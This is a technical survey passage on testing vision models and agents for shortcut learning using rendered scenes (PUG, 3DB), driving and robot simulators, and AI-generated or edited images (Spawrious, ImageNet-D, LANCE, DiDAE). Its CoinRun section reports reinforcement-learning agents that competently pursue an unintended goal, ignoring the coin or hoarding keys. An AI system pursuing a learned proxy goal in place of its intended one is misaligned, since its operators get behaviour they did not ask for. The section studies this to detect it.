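A renderer draws the whole picture from a description of the scene, so a tester can change the object, its pose, its texture, the lighting, the camera or the location one at a time. In a composed dataset, by contrast, each bird keeps the pose and lighting of its original photograph. Rendering also produces correct shadows and leaves no pasted edge that could reveal the class. A renderer draws exactly the settings it receives, whereas a text-to-image model may not depict everything in its prompt.

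A simulator runs over time, so the model's actions affect what it sees next, and some shortcuts do visible harm only in that setting. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Wen, Qian and colleagues, 2022) discusses networks that learn to drive by imitating experts from recent video. Experts drive smoothly, so their next action is nearly always the same as their last one, which the network can infer from the earlier frames. A network that copies the last action does well on recorded drives, including those held out for validation. But when it drives, it may never start again after stopping at a red light, because its last action was to stand still.

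### Rendering test images with PUG

Researchers at Meta and the Mila institute built PUG (Photorealistic Unreal Graphics) on the Unreal Engine, software for making video games. As they describe in *PUG* (2023), they collect 3D objects and backgrounds, import them into the engine's editor and script a scene in which each factor is adjustable. They then compile the scene into a program that runs on a server. The user lists settings in a configuration file, and a Python library sends them to the program, which arranges the scene, freezes it and returns an image. Each image takes about a second, so 64 graphics processors can render 200,000 images in about an hour.

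One of the resulting datasets, PUG: Animals, contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles, which makes 215,040 images. No factor predicts any other, so a tester can create a correlation by leaving some images out of the training set. A ResNet-50 trained on 50 of the backgrounds correctly classified 80% of the images with the other 14 backgrounds. It was much less accurate when trained on only 30 backgrounds.

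Adding images of a few animals on all the backgrounds made the results worse, even though it gave the network more training data. A plausible explanation is that the network learned a shortcut, treating the extra backgrounds as evidence for those few animals because they appeared in training with no others. But adding images of some animals with all the textures improved accuracy once at least ten animals were included, so adding variation for only some animals doesn't always hurt.

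Another dataset, PUG: ImageNet, is for classifiers already trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. It has 88,328 images of 724 objects from 151 ImageNet classes, and only one factor varies at a time. These are the accuracies, in percent, of five of the eleven models tested:

| Model | ImageNet photographs | Object turned (yaw) | Object tilted (roll) | Size | Texture | Background | Light |
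|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 38.0 | 22.9 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 29.5 | 13.6 |
| ViT-Large | 85.8 | 52.4 | 28.4 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 34.6 | 8.9 |
| ViT-Base, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 84.3 | 38.0 | 20.5 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 26.6 | 4.1 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 56.9 | 34.2 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 51.8 | 26.4 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 33.0 | 4.3 |

All eleven models were least accurate when the lighting varied. Swin was the most accurate when the background varied, although ViT-Large did better on ordinary photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy on the rendered images, but with eleven models a correlation would have to exceed about 0.6 to be significant.

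ResNet-50's 52-point drop may not be entirely due to unusual backgrounds. The first column is for photographs and the others are for 3D models from a subset of the classes, and the comparison includes no score for the same 3D models in a plain, unshifted scene. Low accuracy in dim light also need not come from a shortcut, because the object may be hard to see.

PUG: SPAR tests models that match images with captions, and it uses rendered scenes to remove a shortcut found in an older benchmark, ARO. ARO might show a horse eating grass and offer the captions "the horse eating the grass" and "the grass eating the horse". A model can reject the second without looking at the picture. In the rendered scenes, an elephant is as likely to be on the left as on the right, so a model can't pick the correct caption from the wording alone. When ten models had to choose between a correct caption and one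 with left and right exchanged, all scored between 46.7% and 52.0% on pictures of a single animal, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers then trained a CLIP model further on about 250,000 rendered images with captions. Its average score on ARO rose from 57.3% to 65.4%, but its left-right score on single animals rose only from 49.8% to 50.8%. Someone who looked only at ARO would have thought that the model had learned a good deal about how objects relate.

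### Separating shortcuts from rendering effects

The main objection to tests of this kind is that a model may fail because the images are rendered, whatever they show. If $A_{\text{photo}}$ is the accuracy on photographs, $A_{\text{plain}}$ the accuracy on rendered objects in an easy scene, and $A_{\text{shifted}}$ the accuracy after the tester changes one factor, then

$$A_{\text{photo}}-A_{\text{shifted}}=(A_{\text{photo}}-A_{\text{plain}})+(A_{\text{plain}}-A_{\text{shifted}}).$$

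The first difference on the right includes the effect of rendering, and only the second is due to the changed factor. To separate them, the tester needs $A_{\text{plain}}$, a baseline of unshifted rendered images.

Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) measured this baseline with 3DB, a testing framework that uses the 3D program Blender. The user supplies 3D models and environments and chooses "controls", such as rotation, zoom or background. A search policy picks combinations of settings to render, the vision model classifies the images, and a dashboard displays where it failed. The team tested a ResNet-18 on objects from 16 ImageNet classes, starting with easy poses on a white background. The model recognized the rendered banana 96.8% of the time, compared with 82.0% for photographs of bananas, and the baseball 100% of the time, compared with 66.0%. But it recognized the bowl only 17.5%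 of the time (84.0% in photographs) and the mug 13.4% (42.0%), so a low score for the bowl on a new background would be weak evidence that the background caused the errors.

Even with a baseline, researchers can misread the cause of a drop in accuracy. Leclerc and colleagues rendered the mug in 408 environments, and the network did best with skies, fields and mountains and worst indoors and in cities. Accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose, so clutter is a better explanation than a shortcut linking mugs to kitchens, which one would expect to help indoors. Factors can also interact. The network was generally very accurate on an orange at 2x zoom, but failed at that zoom in one well-lit mountain scene.

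Paired scenes that differ only in the suspected shortcut, like the images of each bird in Waterbirds-2S, give clearer evidence. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so they rendered a mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee from viewpoints that showed the inside. The network's prediction was the same for every mixture at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee, and more water made "bucket" more likely. Every image was rendered, so rendering can't explain the difference. In another test, the team put seven animal skins on eight objects. Accuracy on images that the network had previously classified correctly fell by 90–95%, and the predictions usually matched the skin rather than the shape.

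Pairing also makes a test more precise. Suppose a model classifies 700 of 1,000 scenes correctly with the usual background and 600 of 1,000 with a changed one. If the two sets of scenes are unrelated, the 95% margin of error on the 10-point difference is about 4.2 points. If they are the same scenes, and the model gets 120 right only with the usual background and 20 right only with the changed one, the margin is about 2.2 points.

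Neither control shows that the model would behave the same way outside the simulator, which has to be checked in real scenes. A network that has trouble recognizing rendered mugs, for example, may rely on their contents more than it does in photographs. Leclerc and colleagues ran such a check in a studio that they had modeled in 3D. For each object, they chose five rendered scenes that the network had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified. They recreated all ten with the real object, using a phone app to match its position, and photographed them. In 85% of cases, the network was either right on both the render and the photograph or wrong on both. Because half of the chosen renders were failures, agreement would have been about 50% if the simulation had no predictive value.

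The agreement was weaker for metal objects such as the hammer and the drill, whose reflections are difficult to reproduce. The scenes also differed only in the object's position and orientation. The 85% agreement is therefore good support for 3DB's findings about pose, but much weaker support for those about animal skins or coffee. A tester would need photographs of real mugs to support a claim about real coffee.

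A newer generator, the *BEHAVIOR Vision Suite* (2024), renders customizable indoor scenes with the OmniGibson simulator. Better realism should narrow the gap, but the same three controls are still necessary.

### Planting and swapping correlations for agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, built eight tasks for such agents, four in the driving simulator CARLA and four in Robosuite, which simulates a robot arm. In each task, a correlation present in training changes in the test. The scores below are test rewards, where 1 is what an ordinary agent, trained with the standard algorithm SAC, earned under the training conditions. RSC-SAC is the team's own method.

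| Task | In training | In the test | SAC | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | heavy traffic by day, none in the evening | the reverse | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| CarType | slow trucks, fast motorcycles | the reverse | 0.63 | 1.03 |
| Crossing | pedestrian crosses on green | pedestrian crosses on red | 0.81 | 1.04 |
| Behavior | other car speeds up | other car slows down and blocks | 0.13 | 1.02 |
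| Lift | green cube on the left, red on the right | the reverse | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Wipe | direction of the dirt matches the side of the cube | the reverse | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Stack | cube and plate on the same side | on opposite sides | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Door | low handle on a near door, high on a far one | the reverse | 0.08 | 0.61 |

Averaged over the eight tasks, the results for all the methods were:

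| Method | What it adds to SAC | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | nothing | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| RMDP-G | Gaussian noise in the states | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| RMDP-U | uniform noise in the states | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| ATLA | states chosen by an adversary | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| DBC | features meant to be invariant | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Active | extra practice where the model is uncertain | 0.99 | 0.38 |
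| MoCoDA | recombined parts of recorded states | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| RSC-SAC | one part of the state swapped, outcome predicted again | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Methods that protect an agent against small random disturbances did no better on average than plain SAC, probably because evening traffic isn't a small disturbance. Scores after the change also have to be compared with scores before it. DBC scored 0.01 on the Door task both times because it never learned to open the door, so its low score after the change isn't evidence of a shortcut.

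RSC-SAC picks one part of a recorded state, such as the cube's colour, and replaces it with the value from another state that differs a lot in that part and little elsewhere. A learned model then predicts what would happen next. The test breaks correlations in much the same way, so its tasks suit the method well. The same comparison would be useful on shortcuts that aren't separate entries in the state.

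The agents also receive no images, only between 12 and 110 numbers that describe the scene. The objection about rendering therefore doesn't apply, but the results don't show whether a camera-based agent would learn the same shortcuts.

Ding and colleagues distinguish two kinds of correlation. In Brightness, CarType, Lift and Wipe, one of the two linked features is irrelevant to the task, while in the other four tasks both matter. A robot arm that has only stacked a cube on a plate on one side may fail when the plate is on the other side, because it never practised the movement this requires. A penalty that pushed the network to use fewer inputs made SAC more robust in the first kind of task but not in the second. I would expect this result from a shortcut repair if the agent's problem in the second kind is partly a lack of skill.

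### Goal misgeneralization in CoinRun

A low reward after the environment changes can mean that the agent has become incompetent or that it is competently doing the wrong thing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call the second case goal misgeneralization and design tests that distinguish it from the first.

Their best-known test uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going right earned the same reward as seeking the coin. In the test, the coin was somewhere else. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

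An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the team measured how often agents would have hit an invisible coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the right missed it somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin influenced them at least a little. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

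The agent might have learned to go right, or it might have learned to go to the wall behind the coin. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. Two parts of the agent had thus learned different shortcuts, so a tester who looked only at the critic's estimates would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

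They also proposed a formal definition. Let $\tau$ be the agent's path through the test level, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ the probability of that path averaged over agents that pursue various goals, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ its probability averaged over policies with no goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the test reward is low and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

In a small grid world, this measure put the probability of being goal-directed at 99.99% for a policy that went to the goal's old position and about 7% for one that got stuck. The calculation is impractical in larger environments, so testers there have to rely on simpler signs of competence, such as whether the agent survives to the end of the level.

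Other games separated other pairs of features. An agent trained to reach a yellow line then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Scimeca and colleagues found the same preference for colour over shape in image classifiers. In another game, an agent earned reward for opening chests with keys. After training where keys were scarce, it collected keys it didn't need when they were plentiful.

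The amount of variety needed to prevent the problem is less clear. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. But in a maze game where the reward had always been in a region near one corner, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept using location until that region was quite large. Results also depend on what the agent is allowed to learn during the test. The ACE agent in *CoinRun* (2023) kept learning in levels with moved coins, though without reward information, so its score isn't comparable with that of an agent that has never seen such levels.

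### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Their training data allow many shortcuts because each laboratory usually films only a few tasks, in its own room and from its own camera position. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo et al., 2025) studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes from many laboratories. In a simulator, it tested three models trained on this collection. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection.

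They explain this with a formula. Let $u$ be a relevant factor, such as the object's position, and $v$ an irrelevant one, such as the viewpoint. Take two equally large sub-datasets that share no values of either factor, with $u$ and $v$ independent within each. If $C$ is the sum of the four entropies (the variety, in bits, of $u$ and of $v$ in each sub-dataset), the normalized mutual information between the factors is

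$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}=\frac{4}{C+4}.$$

With one viewpoint and one position in each sub-dataset, $C=0$ and the link is perfect. With four equally likely viewpoints and four positions in each, $C=8$ and the value falls to a third. Xing and colleagues conclude that more variety weakens the shortcut. But $I(u,v)$ stays at one bit, because the viewpoint still identifies the sub-dataset an episode comes from. Variety makes that bit a smaller part of what the model has to learn, but removing it requires overlap between the sub-datasets.

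In the simulated benchmark LIBERO, the team paired one range of viewpoints with one set of object positions and a second range with a second set, then swapped the pairings for the test. The failure also occurred on a real robot. The team trained a model called π0 on one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction from viewpoint A, it carried out the first.

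Ordinary robot benchmarks can fail to detect that a model ignores its instructions. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without any instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated household tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with them. In most of these scenes, the picture alone shows what to do. The second model's score is therefore no evidence that it followed its instructions, although it may have done so. Training a model without instructions is an easy check that any designer of such a test can run.

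A better test gives the model different instructions in the same scene. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the training data linked the word "red" with a downward movement, and the test moved the red object to the top. The model GR00T-N1.6 scored 100% on instructions that named a position, so the robot could still make the movements. It scored 5% on instructions that named a colour, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two objects. This means the model was still following the association from training, which was now wrong.

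The LIBERO-CF benchmark, from *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), gives models different feasible instructions in familiar scenes. The paper also proposes a fix, Counterfactual Action Guidance, which compares the model's action with one predicted without the instruction and amplifies the difference. On real robots, a version of this method improved task success by 17.2% on average.

Strengthening the instruction may not help if the instruction is itself the source of the shortcut. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six VLAs and recorded where the gripper first closed. They either moved the requested object or left the scene alone and requested another object in it. The two changes together reveal what guides the arm:

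| What guides the arm | After the object moves | After the request changes |
|---|---|---|
| The familiar scene | the object's old place | the place of the scene's original task |
| The wording of the instruction | the object's old place | where the newly requested object was in training |
| The object in the image | the object's new place | where the requested object is now |

Moving the object can't distinguish between the first two rows. Five models almost always returned to the object's old place, and the sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. Changing the request showed that three models followed the scene. The other three, including π0.5 in most attempts, followed the wording to a remembered place.

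Zhang and colleagues then examined π0.5, where the instruction can affect the action by two routes: through the part that processes the image, or directly. The unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts, by a stricter count that excluded ambiguous reaches. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The model had therefore been locating the object and using that information, but the direct route usually overrode it. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference (199 of 200 attempts still reached the object), because both routes directed the model to the same place.

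Their repair strengthens the first route and suppresses the second while the model generates its actions, and it needs no further training. Amplifying the whole instruction would strengthen both routes. On a LIBERO test with moved objects, the repair raised π0.5's task success from 16.6% to 40.8%.

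## Generating and editing test images with AI models

A simulator can only show objects that someone has modeled in 3D. With an image-generating model, the tester describes the picture in words instead, and the result usually looks more like a photograph. The tester can generate whole images from prompts that name the class, the background and any other factor to control. This can produce any combination of class and shortcut, however rare it is in real photographs. The tester can also start with a real photograph and have the model edit one factor, which gives a pair of images that should differ only in that factor.

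### Spawrious: whole images from a prompt

Lynch and colleagues generated the dog pictures in Spawrious from prompts that begin "one [fur] [animal] [pose] [location], [time of day]" and end with phrases such as "highly detailed". The fur can be black, brown, white or unspecified, and the pose can be sitting, running or unspecified. The time of day has six options, so there are 72 possible prompts for each pair of breed and location.

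Stable Diffusion v1.4 generated the images but sometimes ignored part of the prompt and left out the dog, so the team had a second model caption every image and kept those whose captions contained important keywords such as "dog". This filter is loose because a caption like "a dog in the snow" doesn't confirm that the dog is a corgi. In the many-to-many splits, the background only narrows four breeds to two, yet networks still reached 98–99% accuracy on new images with the training backgrounds. They could therefore tell apart at least the two breeds in each pair, which is some indirect evidence that the breeds are mostly right. If the captioning model has trouble recognizing dogs in deserts, the filter will also remove images that would have been the hardest for the classifiers.

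Four breeds and six locations (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow) make 24 cells with 3,168 images each. The published total of 152,064 counts each image twice, once for each kind of correlation. If a model is right 80% of the time, its measured accuracy on one cell has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. The uncertainty is actually larger, because the images in a cell come from only 72 prompt wordings and resemble each other more than separately taken photographs do.

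Both kinds of split have two training environments (the 97% and 87% halves in the one-to-one case), and every test image shows a breed on a background it never had in training. The table gives the test accuracy, in percent, of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The last three methods are designed to make the network's features similar across the training environments.

| Method | One-to-one, easy | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, easy | Many-to-many, hard |
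|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 58.7 |
| GroupDRO | 80.6 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 60.9 |
| IRM | 75.5 | 74.9 | 76.2 | 60.9 |
| CORAL | 89.7 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 68.0 |
| CausIRL | 89.3 | 80.4 | 85.8 | 68.9 |
| MMD-AAE | 78.8 | 72.7 | 80.6 | 54.4 |

No method exceeds 70% on the many-to-many hard split, though Lynch and colleagues incorrectly say this of all the hard splits. The ranking of methods also depends on the network. MMD-AAE had the best average of the six methods with the smaller ResNet-18 (71.9%), but did no better than ERM with the ResNet-50. Small gaps in the table may not mean much, because the paper reports an uncertainty of ±0.09 for ERM's 71.3%, which is probably a fraction and so equals nine percentage points.

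The wrong answers are better evidence of a shortcut than the low accuracy is. The model trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM) classified bulldogs on mountains as dachshunds, the breed that appeared on mountains in training. If the images had only been confusing, there would be no reason to expect the errors to favour dachshunds.

Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by how well ERM did on 20 random splits for each kind of correlation, and they offer no theory of why some splits are harder. ERM pools the two training environments, and the three many-to-many levels then differ only in which backgrounds go with which breeds. Yet ERM's accuracy with a ResNet-50 is 83.8% on the easy level, 53.1% on the medium one and 58.7% on the hard one. With a ResNet-18, the hard level does have the lowest accuracy (47.0%, compared with 51.4% for medium). Choosing a split because ERM failed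 on it also makes other methods look slightly better by comparison.

Later models score much higher. Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026), in *A^2*, use the attention map of a small vision model to find the main object, crop the image around it and pass only the crop to a larger model. They compared this with several other approaches on the two hard splits:

| Classifier | One-to-one, average | One-to-one, worst group | Many-to-many, average | Many-to-many, worst group |
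|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on DINOv2 features | 87.8 | 77.7 | 79.7 | 52.4 |
| DFR on the same features | 95.7 | 89.9 | 88.0 | 73.9 |
| OpenCLIP, no training on the dataset | 89.8 | 82.0 | 92.4 | 82.1 |
| OpenCLIP with A² crops | 92.8 | 85.0 | 94.0 | 85.4 |

The underlying models are far larger than those of 2023 and were pretrained on much more data, so these scores don't show that mitigation methods have improved by 25 points since then. OpenCLIP was not trained on the Spawrious training images, so the planted correlation could not affect it, and its 92.4% mainly reflects how well it could already recognize the breeds. The first row is more informative about shortcuts, because even with features from a 1.1-billion-parameter model, a linear classifier trained on the biased images was only 52.4% accurate on its worst group.

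Unlike Waterbirds images, Spawrious images have no separate layers for the animal and the background, so a tester can't show the same dog in all six places. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes a way around this. Two segmentation models each outline the dog, and the method accepts an outline only if they agree. A tester could also use these outlines to check for unintended correlations introduced by the generator. For example, if the generator tends to draw dogs in the snow with thicker coats, the coat becomes part of the shortcut. The tester could cut out the dogs and train a classifier to predict the location from the dog alone. If the classifier succeeds, something besides the background changes with the location, although this might only be the light.

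### ImageNet-D: keeping only the failures

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate objects from 113 categories in 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, with prompts such as "a backpack in the wheat field". CLIP classified 94–96% of these images correctly, compared with 74.6% of ImageNet photographs, so the dataset includes only images that four chosen models all misclassified. People then removed images that were poor or didn't show the object, which left 4,835.

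A ResNet-101 classified 12.6% of the ImageNet-D images correctly, compared with 67.7% on ImageNet. A CLIP model that wasn't among the four used for selection scored 21.9%, compared with 68.0%. But most of this drop probably comes from the selection. When the team selected ordinary ImageNet photographs in the same way, the same CLIP model scored only 11.1% on them. ImageNet-D is a useful collection of hard images, but its scores don't measure how much unusual backgrounds hurt a model. The unselected pool would measure that better, and CLIP made few errors on it.

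The scores of the two kinds of model in the study aren't comparable either. Classifiers had to pick from the whole list of categories, whereas models that answer questions about images, such as LLaVA, chose between the right answer and the wrong answer that CLIP found most likely. LLaVA's 49.7% is therefore no better than guessing. (*Escaping the SpuriVerse*, from 2025, is a benchmark of spurious correlations made for vision-language models.)

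Keeping only the images that classifiers fail on makes the human check essential. Suppose a generator leaves out the object in 1% of 100,000 images, and the classifiers all fail on 2% of the rest. The selected set will contain 1,980 real failures and 1,000 images with no object, so the share of faulty images rises from 1% to 34%. Selection also leaves most pairs of category and setting without an image. The 113 categories and 547 settings make 61,811 possible pairs, far more than there are images, so a tester can't compare one object across all the settings.

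Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on generated images that the four models had classified correctly. Its accuracy on ImageNet-D rose from 8.6% to 27.9%. On ObjectNet, a set of real photographs with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints, it reached 26.1%, only 1.3 points more than a network fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Much of the gain on ImageNet-D may therefore come from the network adapting to Stable Diffusion's images. Mitigation methods that train on generated images should be tested on real photographs or on images from a different generator.

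### LANCE: editing one factor of a photograph

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automated the second procedure. A captioning model, BLIP-2, first describes the photograph. A language model then rewrites one part of the caption: its subject, an object, the background, an adjective or the medium (for instance, from photograph to painting). Stable Diffusion edits the photograph to match the new caption, and the tester compares the classifier's answers on the original and edited images. The team trained the language model, LLaMA-7B, to rewrite captions using about 600 example edits written by GPT-3.5.

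The image edit is the hardest step, because changing one word of a prompt can change the whole picture. LANCE works backwards from the photograph to the random noise from which Stable Diffusion could have produced it, then generates the image again from that noise with the new caption. For part of this process it reuses the attention maps of the original, which preserve the layout. How much of the process this should cover depends on the edit, since changing the weather requires more freedom than changing the colour of a hat. LANCE tries several values and checks each result with CLIP. If $E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's encoders for images and text, $x$ and $c$ the original photograph and caption, and $x'$ and $c'$ the edited ones, the check uses

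$$\cos\big(E_I(x')-E_I(x),\ E_T(c')-E_T(c)\big).$$

A high cosine means that the image changed in the same direction as the caption. The paper gives the formula as one minus this cosine but keeps images whose value is above the threshold, so anyone who rebuilds the filter should check that it keeps the good edits.

A separate filter compares each new word with the class name, so that "dog" can't become "cat" in a picture labelled "dog". It misses cases where the label depends on something the word doesn't mention. For the class "space bar", it allowed the edit from "typewriter" to "painting", although a painting has no space bar.

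Prabhu and colleagues tested LANCE on 15 ImageNet classes for which models are known to rely on context. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Test images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 56.3 |
| Regenerated without an edit | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| One random word changed | 78.8 | 81.9 | 85.8 | 50.1 |
| LANCE edits | 74.0 | 79.0 | 81.2 | 48.3 |

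The second row is a baseline, like plain rendered objects in a simulator. Passing a photograph through the generator barely affects accuracy, so that step can't explain the drop of four to eight points in the last row.

Two other explanations are possible. Some photographs yield several usable edits and others none, so the first and last rows weight the photographs differently. Comparing each edit with its own original would solve this. The size of the edit may also matter. Background edits changed the models' confidence the most of the five types, but they also alter most of the picture. A fair comparison, as with Alavi's placebo edits, would replace one background that is ordinary for the class with another.

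The most useful result of editing test images is a list of edits that consistently change a model's answer for one class. Prabhu and colleagues group similar edits and look for the groups with the largest effect. They found that a ResNet-50 relied on the dogs' breed to recognize a dog sled, and stopped recognizing the sled when schnauzers replaced the huskies. A composed dataset would have revealed this shortcut only if its designer had already thought to test for it.

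### Choosing an editor and a filter

Newer editors give the tester more choice. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses the inpainting model FLUX.1-Fill, which fills in a chosen region of an image. The method masks the bird in each Waterbirds training image and generates four new backgrounds around it, two with water and two with land. The paper uses the resulting images for training, but the same procedure can produce test images. It leaves the bird unchanged, which LANCE can't guarantee, though a mask drawn too wide would keep a fringe of the old background, as in pasted images. It also can't change the object's own properties, such as colour.

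An image editor that follows written instructions can now change a single object or attribute cheaply. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) used Qwen-Image-3.0 to produce 4,396 edited images in about 17 hours, with prompts that asked for one clearly visible change of this kind. The images cost roughly 643 yuan, or 0.15 yuan each, which leaves checking them as the main cost of a test set.

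Editing models still don't always follow their instructions. *SafetyPairs* (2025) describes a strict filter for failed edits. For each edit, a language model writes about five yes-or-no questions about what should have changed and what should have stayed the same. A second model answers them from the edited image, and the edit is rejected if any answer is wrong. If the second model answers each question correctly 95% of the time, independently, it will accept only about 77% of perfect edits ($0.95^5$). Losing good edits is acceptable when images are easy to generate, as long as the rejections don't fall mainly on one kind of image. *ReactBench* (2026) instead keeps an image that clearly contradicts the instruction, and its question-writing model describes the change that is visible. In a shortcut test, however, that image may belong to a different cell from the one the tester meant to fill.

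An edit can also make changes the tester didn't request. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) shows faces edited with the word "old", where one wording of the accompanying prompt also added glasses and another didn't. In LANCE, changing "woman" to "lifeguard" altered the person's apparent gender and made them muscular. These side effects come from the generator's training data and can produce false findings. Suppose a tester changes women into men to see whether a hair-colour classifier relies on gender. If the edit also darkens the hair, the classifier is right to change its answer, but the tester will mistake that change for reliance on gender.

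This is a particular problem for shortcut tests, because they most need images that contradict common associations. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) introduces SEAM-Bench, a benchmark for editors that scores such edits separately. It has 316 pairs of descriptions that differ in a single attribute. An edit succeeds if it keeps the subject and replaces the old attribute with the new one. A separate score measures how well the edit preserves the other attributes. A tester could run a small version of this on the planned cells before choosing an editor, because an editor that works well on average may still fail in the rarest flip group.

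### Counterfactual generators and the 98% protocol

LANCE chooses its edits without using the classifier. Counterfactual explainers, another family of generators, are designed to find edits that change a particular classifier's prediction. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) introduced a disentangled diffusion autoencoder (DiDAE) that does this without a slow search for each image. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) extended the method and tested it on more datasets.

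A frozen image model such as CLIP first turns the image into a list of numbers, $z$. A "dictionary" supplies directions $v_k$ in that space, each of which ideally stands for one concept, such as blond hair. If $c_k$ is the image's position along direction $k$, the edit moves it to a new position $c_k'$:

$$z'=z+(c_k'-c_k)\,v_k .$$

A diffusion model then turns $z'$ back into an image, using stored noise from the original to keep details such as pose and layout. The new position is the highest or lowest value of $c_k$ in a validation set, so that the edit is visible but within the range of real images. Older methods that move straight across the classifier's decision boundary change every correlated feature at once, which for a blond-hair classifier means hair colour, gender and make-up.

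To measure how well these edits repair a classifier, the researchers first create a biased one by poisoning its training data so that the shortcut agrees with the label in 98% of the images. The test set has 1,000 images, about 250 for each of the four combinations of label and shortcut. In the Square dataset, the label is the brightness of a small square and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. In CelebA-Blond, the label is hair colour and the shortcut is gender. A third dataset, Camelyon17, consists of tissue images in which the hospital predicts the tumour label 100% of the time in the training data.

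For the repair, the generator produces images that change the biased classifier's answer. A "teacher" decides whether each edit altered the core feature or only the shortcut. Edits of the second kind join the training data with the original label, and the classifier trains further. The score, called Gain, is the share of the remaining error that the repair removes. If AGA is the average of the accuracies on the groups,

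$$\text{Gain}=100\times\frac{\text{AGA}_{\text{after}}-\text{AGA}_{\text{before}}}{1-\text{AGA}_{\text{before}}} .$$

| Generator | Images per second, CelebA | Gain, Square | Gain, CelebA-Blond | Gain, Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 15.6 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| FastDiME | 1.5 | 66.3 | 13.1 | 15.3 |
| SCE | 0.02 | 90.6 | 23.4 | 22.2 |
| DiDAE | 14.3 | 77.0 | 35.5 | 35.0 |

SCE, which searches separately for each image, is better on Square but about 700 times slower on CelebA. Its scores on the last two datasets come from a single run, and DiDAE's result on Camelyon17 varied by 10 points between runs.

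Bender and colleagues also report that DiDAE reached a Gain of 80.1 on Square, compared with 20.8 for GroupDRO and 2.0 for DFR. They describe the method as needing no group labels, but it uses similar information from other sources. To get the 80.1, the researchers looked at sample edits and marked each direction as core or spurious. For the results in the table above, the teacher was a classifier trained on unpoisoned data, and the dictionary for CelebA came from annotated attributes. When the researchers' labels replaced that teacher, the Gain on CelebA-Blond fell from 32.7 to 20.9 in one run.

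Gain can also make a small change look large. On a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, the repair raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, a Gain of 21.6. One of the four groups had only 28 images, so classifying one more of them correctly would raise the average by 0.9 points, slightly more than the whole improvement.

DiDAE can also search for unknown shortcuts by ranking the directions in a large dictionary. An edit counts only if it changes the real classifier's prediction and a check with the frozen image model confirms that the intended direction moved. On a classifier for fireboats and lifeboats with a planted water-jet shortcut, 444 edits along the water-jet direction looked promising before decoding, and 92 passed both checks. For a direction labelled "hertfordshire", 309 edits looked promising and 4 passed.

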